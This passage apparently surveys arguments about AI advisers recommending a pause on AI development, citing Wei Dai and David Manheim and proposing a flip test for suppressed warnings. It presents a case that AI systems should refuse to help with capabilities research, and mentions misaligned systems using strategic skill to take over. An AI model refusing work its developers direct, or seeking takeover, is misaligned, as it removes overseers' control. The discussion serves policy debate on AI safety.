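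The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. This is a reason to be cautious about the confidential cases, though the institute has shown them to its funders. A reader also pointed out that influence isn't necessarily good, since helping to write the companies' safety policies is not much of an achievement if those policies are weak. The public example is a decision about research grants and involved human forecasters, so it is weak evidence that AI forecasting will change what governments do. The chief executive expects AI to help by making good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and by letting officials use confidential documents to inform the forecasts.

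### Whether an AI adviser might recommend a pause

If AI advisers became good and widely trusted, leaders could ask them whether to let an intelligence explosion happen at all. In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai suggests that AI systems with good enough strategic judgement might realise that it is too dangerous for AI to keep designing more capable AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the successors safe. They could then persuade people of this and help arrange a worldwide pause.

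Dai previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy so that it could guide people through the whole transition. Strategy may be easier to teach AI, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and developers can build on simpler planning skills. But developers get little feedback in either subject, and the plan works only if the AI systems giving the advice are aligned with human interests, since better strategy would help misaligned systems take over.

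A commenter who had made a similar argument adds that the advisers would need shared standards of reasoning, so that people using different systems could trust each other's conclusions. Otherwise each company could follow whichever adviser recommended carrying on. The commenter expects strategic skill to improve with general AI progress, but thinks this shared trust will require deliberate work on audits and institutions, which the agendas already include.

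The main objection is that developers may not listen. An AI company that wants to continue has a reason to train its model to stop warning people, and another reader of Dai's essay worries that this would work. David Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AI systems should refuse to help build more powerful ones, but Manheim concedes that a company could punish refusals or keep trying until a model complied. If each new version had a 10 per cent chance of complying, 20 attempts would give the company an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that did.

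Outsiders might detect such training with a flip test. They could give a model the same evidence of danger about an AI project and a virus laboratory, and see whether it recommended stopping the AI project less often. This would work only if they could test the models that companies use internally, since those models would do the research.

Another reader notes that many people already understand the danger and lack only the power to coordinate everyone else. Some of them run AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They warned that AI progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the American government to support an international effort to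 develop tools for pacing that progress. Signing a statement is much easier than stopping AI development, but the signatures suggest that ignorance is no longer the main obstacle.

Competition could lead companies to abandon advice that most of them accept. Suppose five companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of heeding a warning to pause. The chance that all five do is 33 per cent, and any company that carried on would put pressure on the rest to resume. An AI adviser would therefore be most useful if it helped the companies write an agreement they could verify, perhaps one that took effect at a trigger point like MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

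Governments would also have to decide whether the warning was right. An AI that argued for a pause would be using the same persuasive skill that makes people fear AI propaganda, on a question where its judgement is hard to test. Governments could assess the warning more easily if the AI named specific facts that inspectors could check, such as how much of its successor's design humans had not reviewed.
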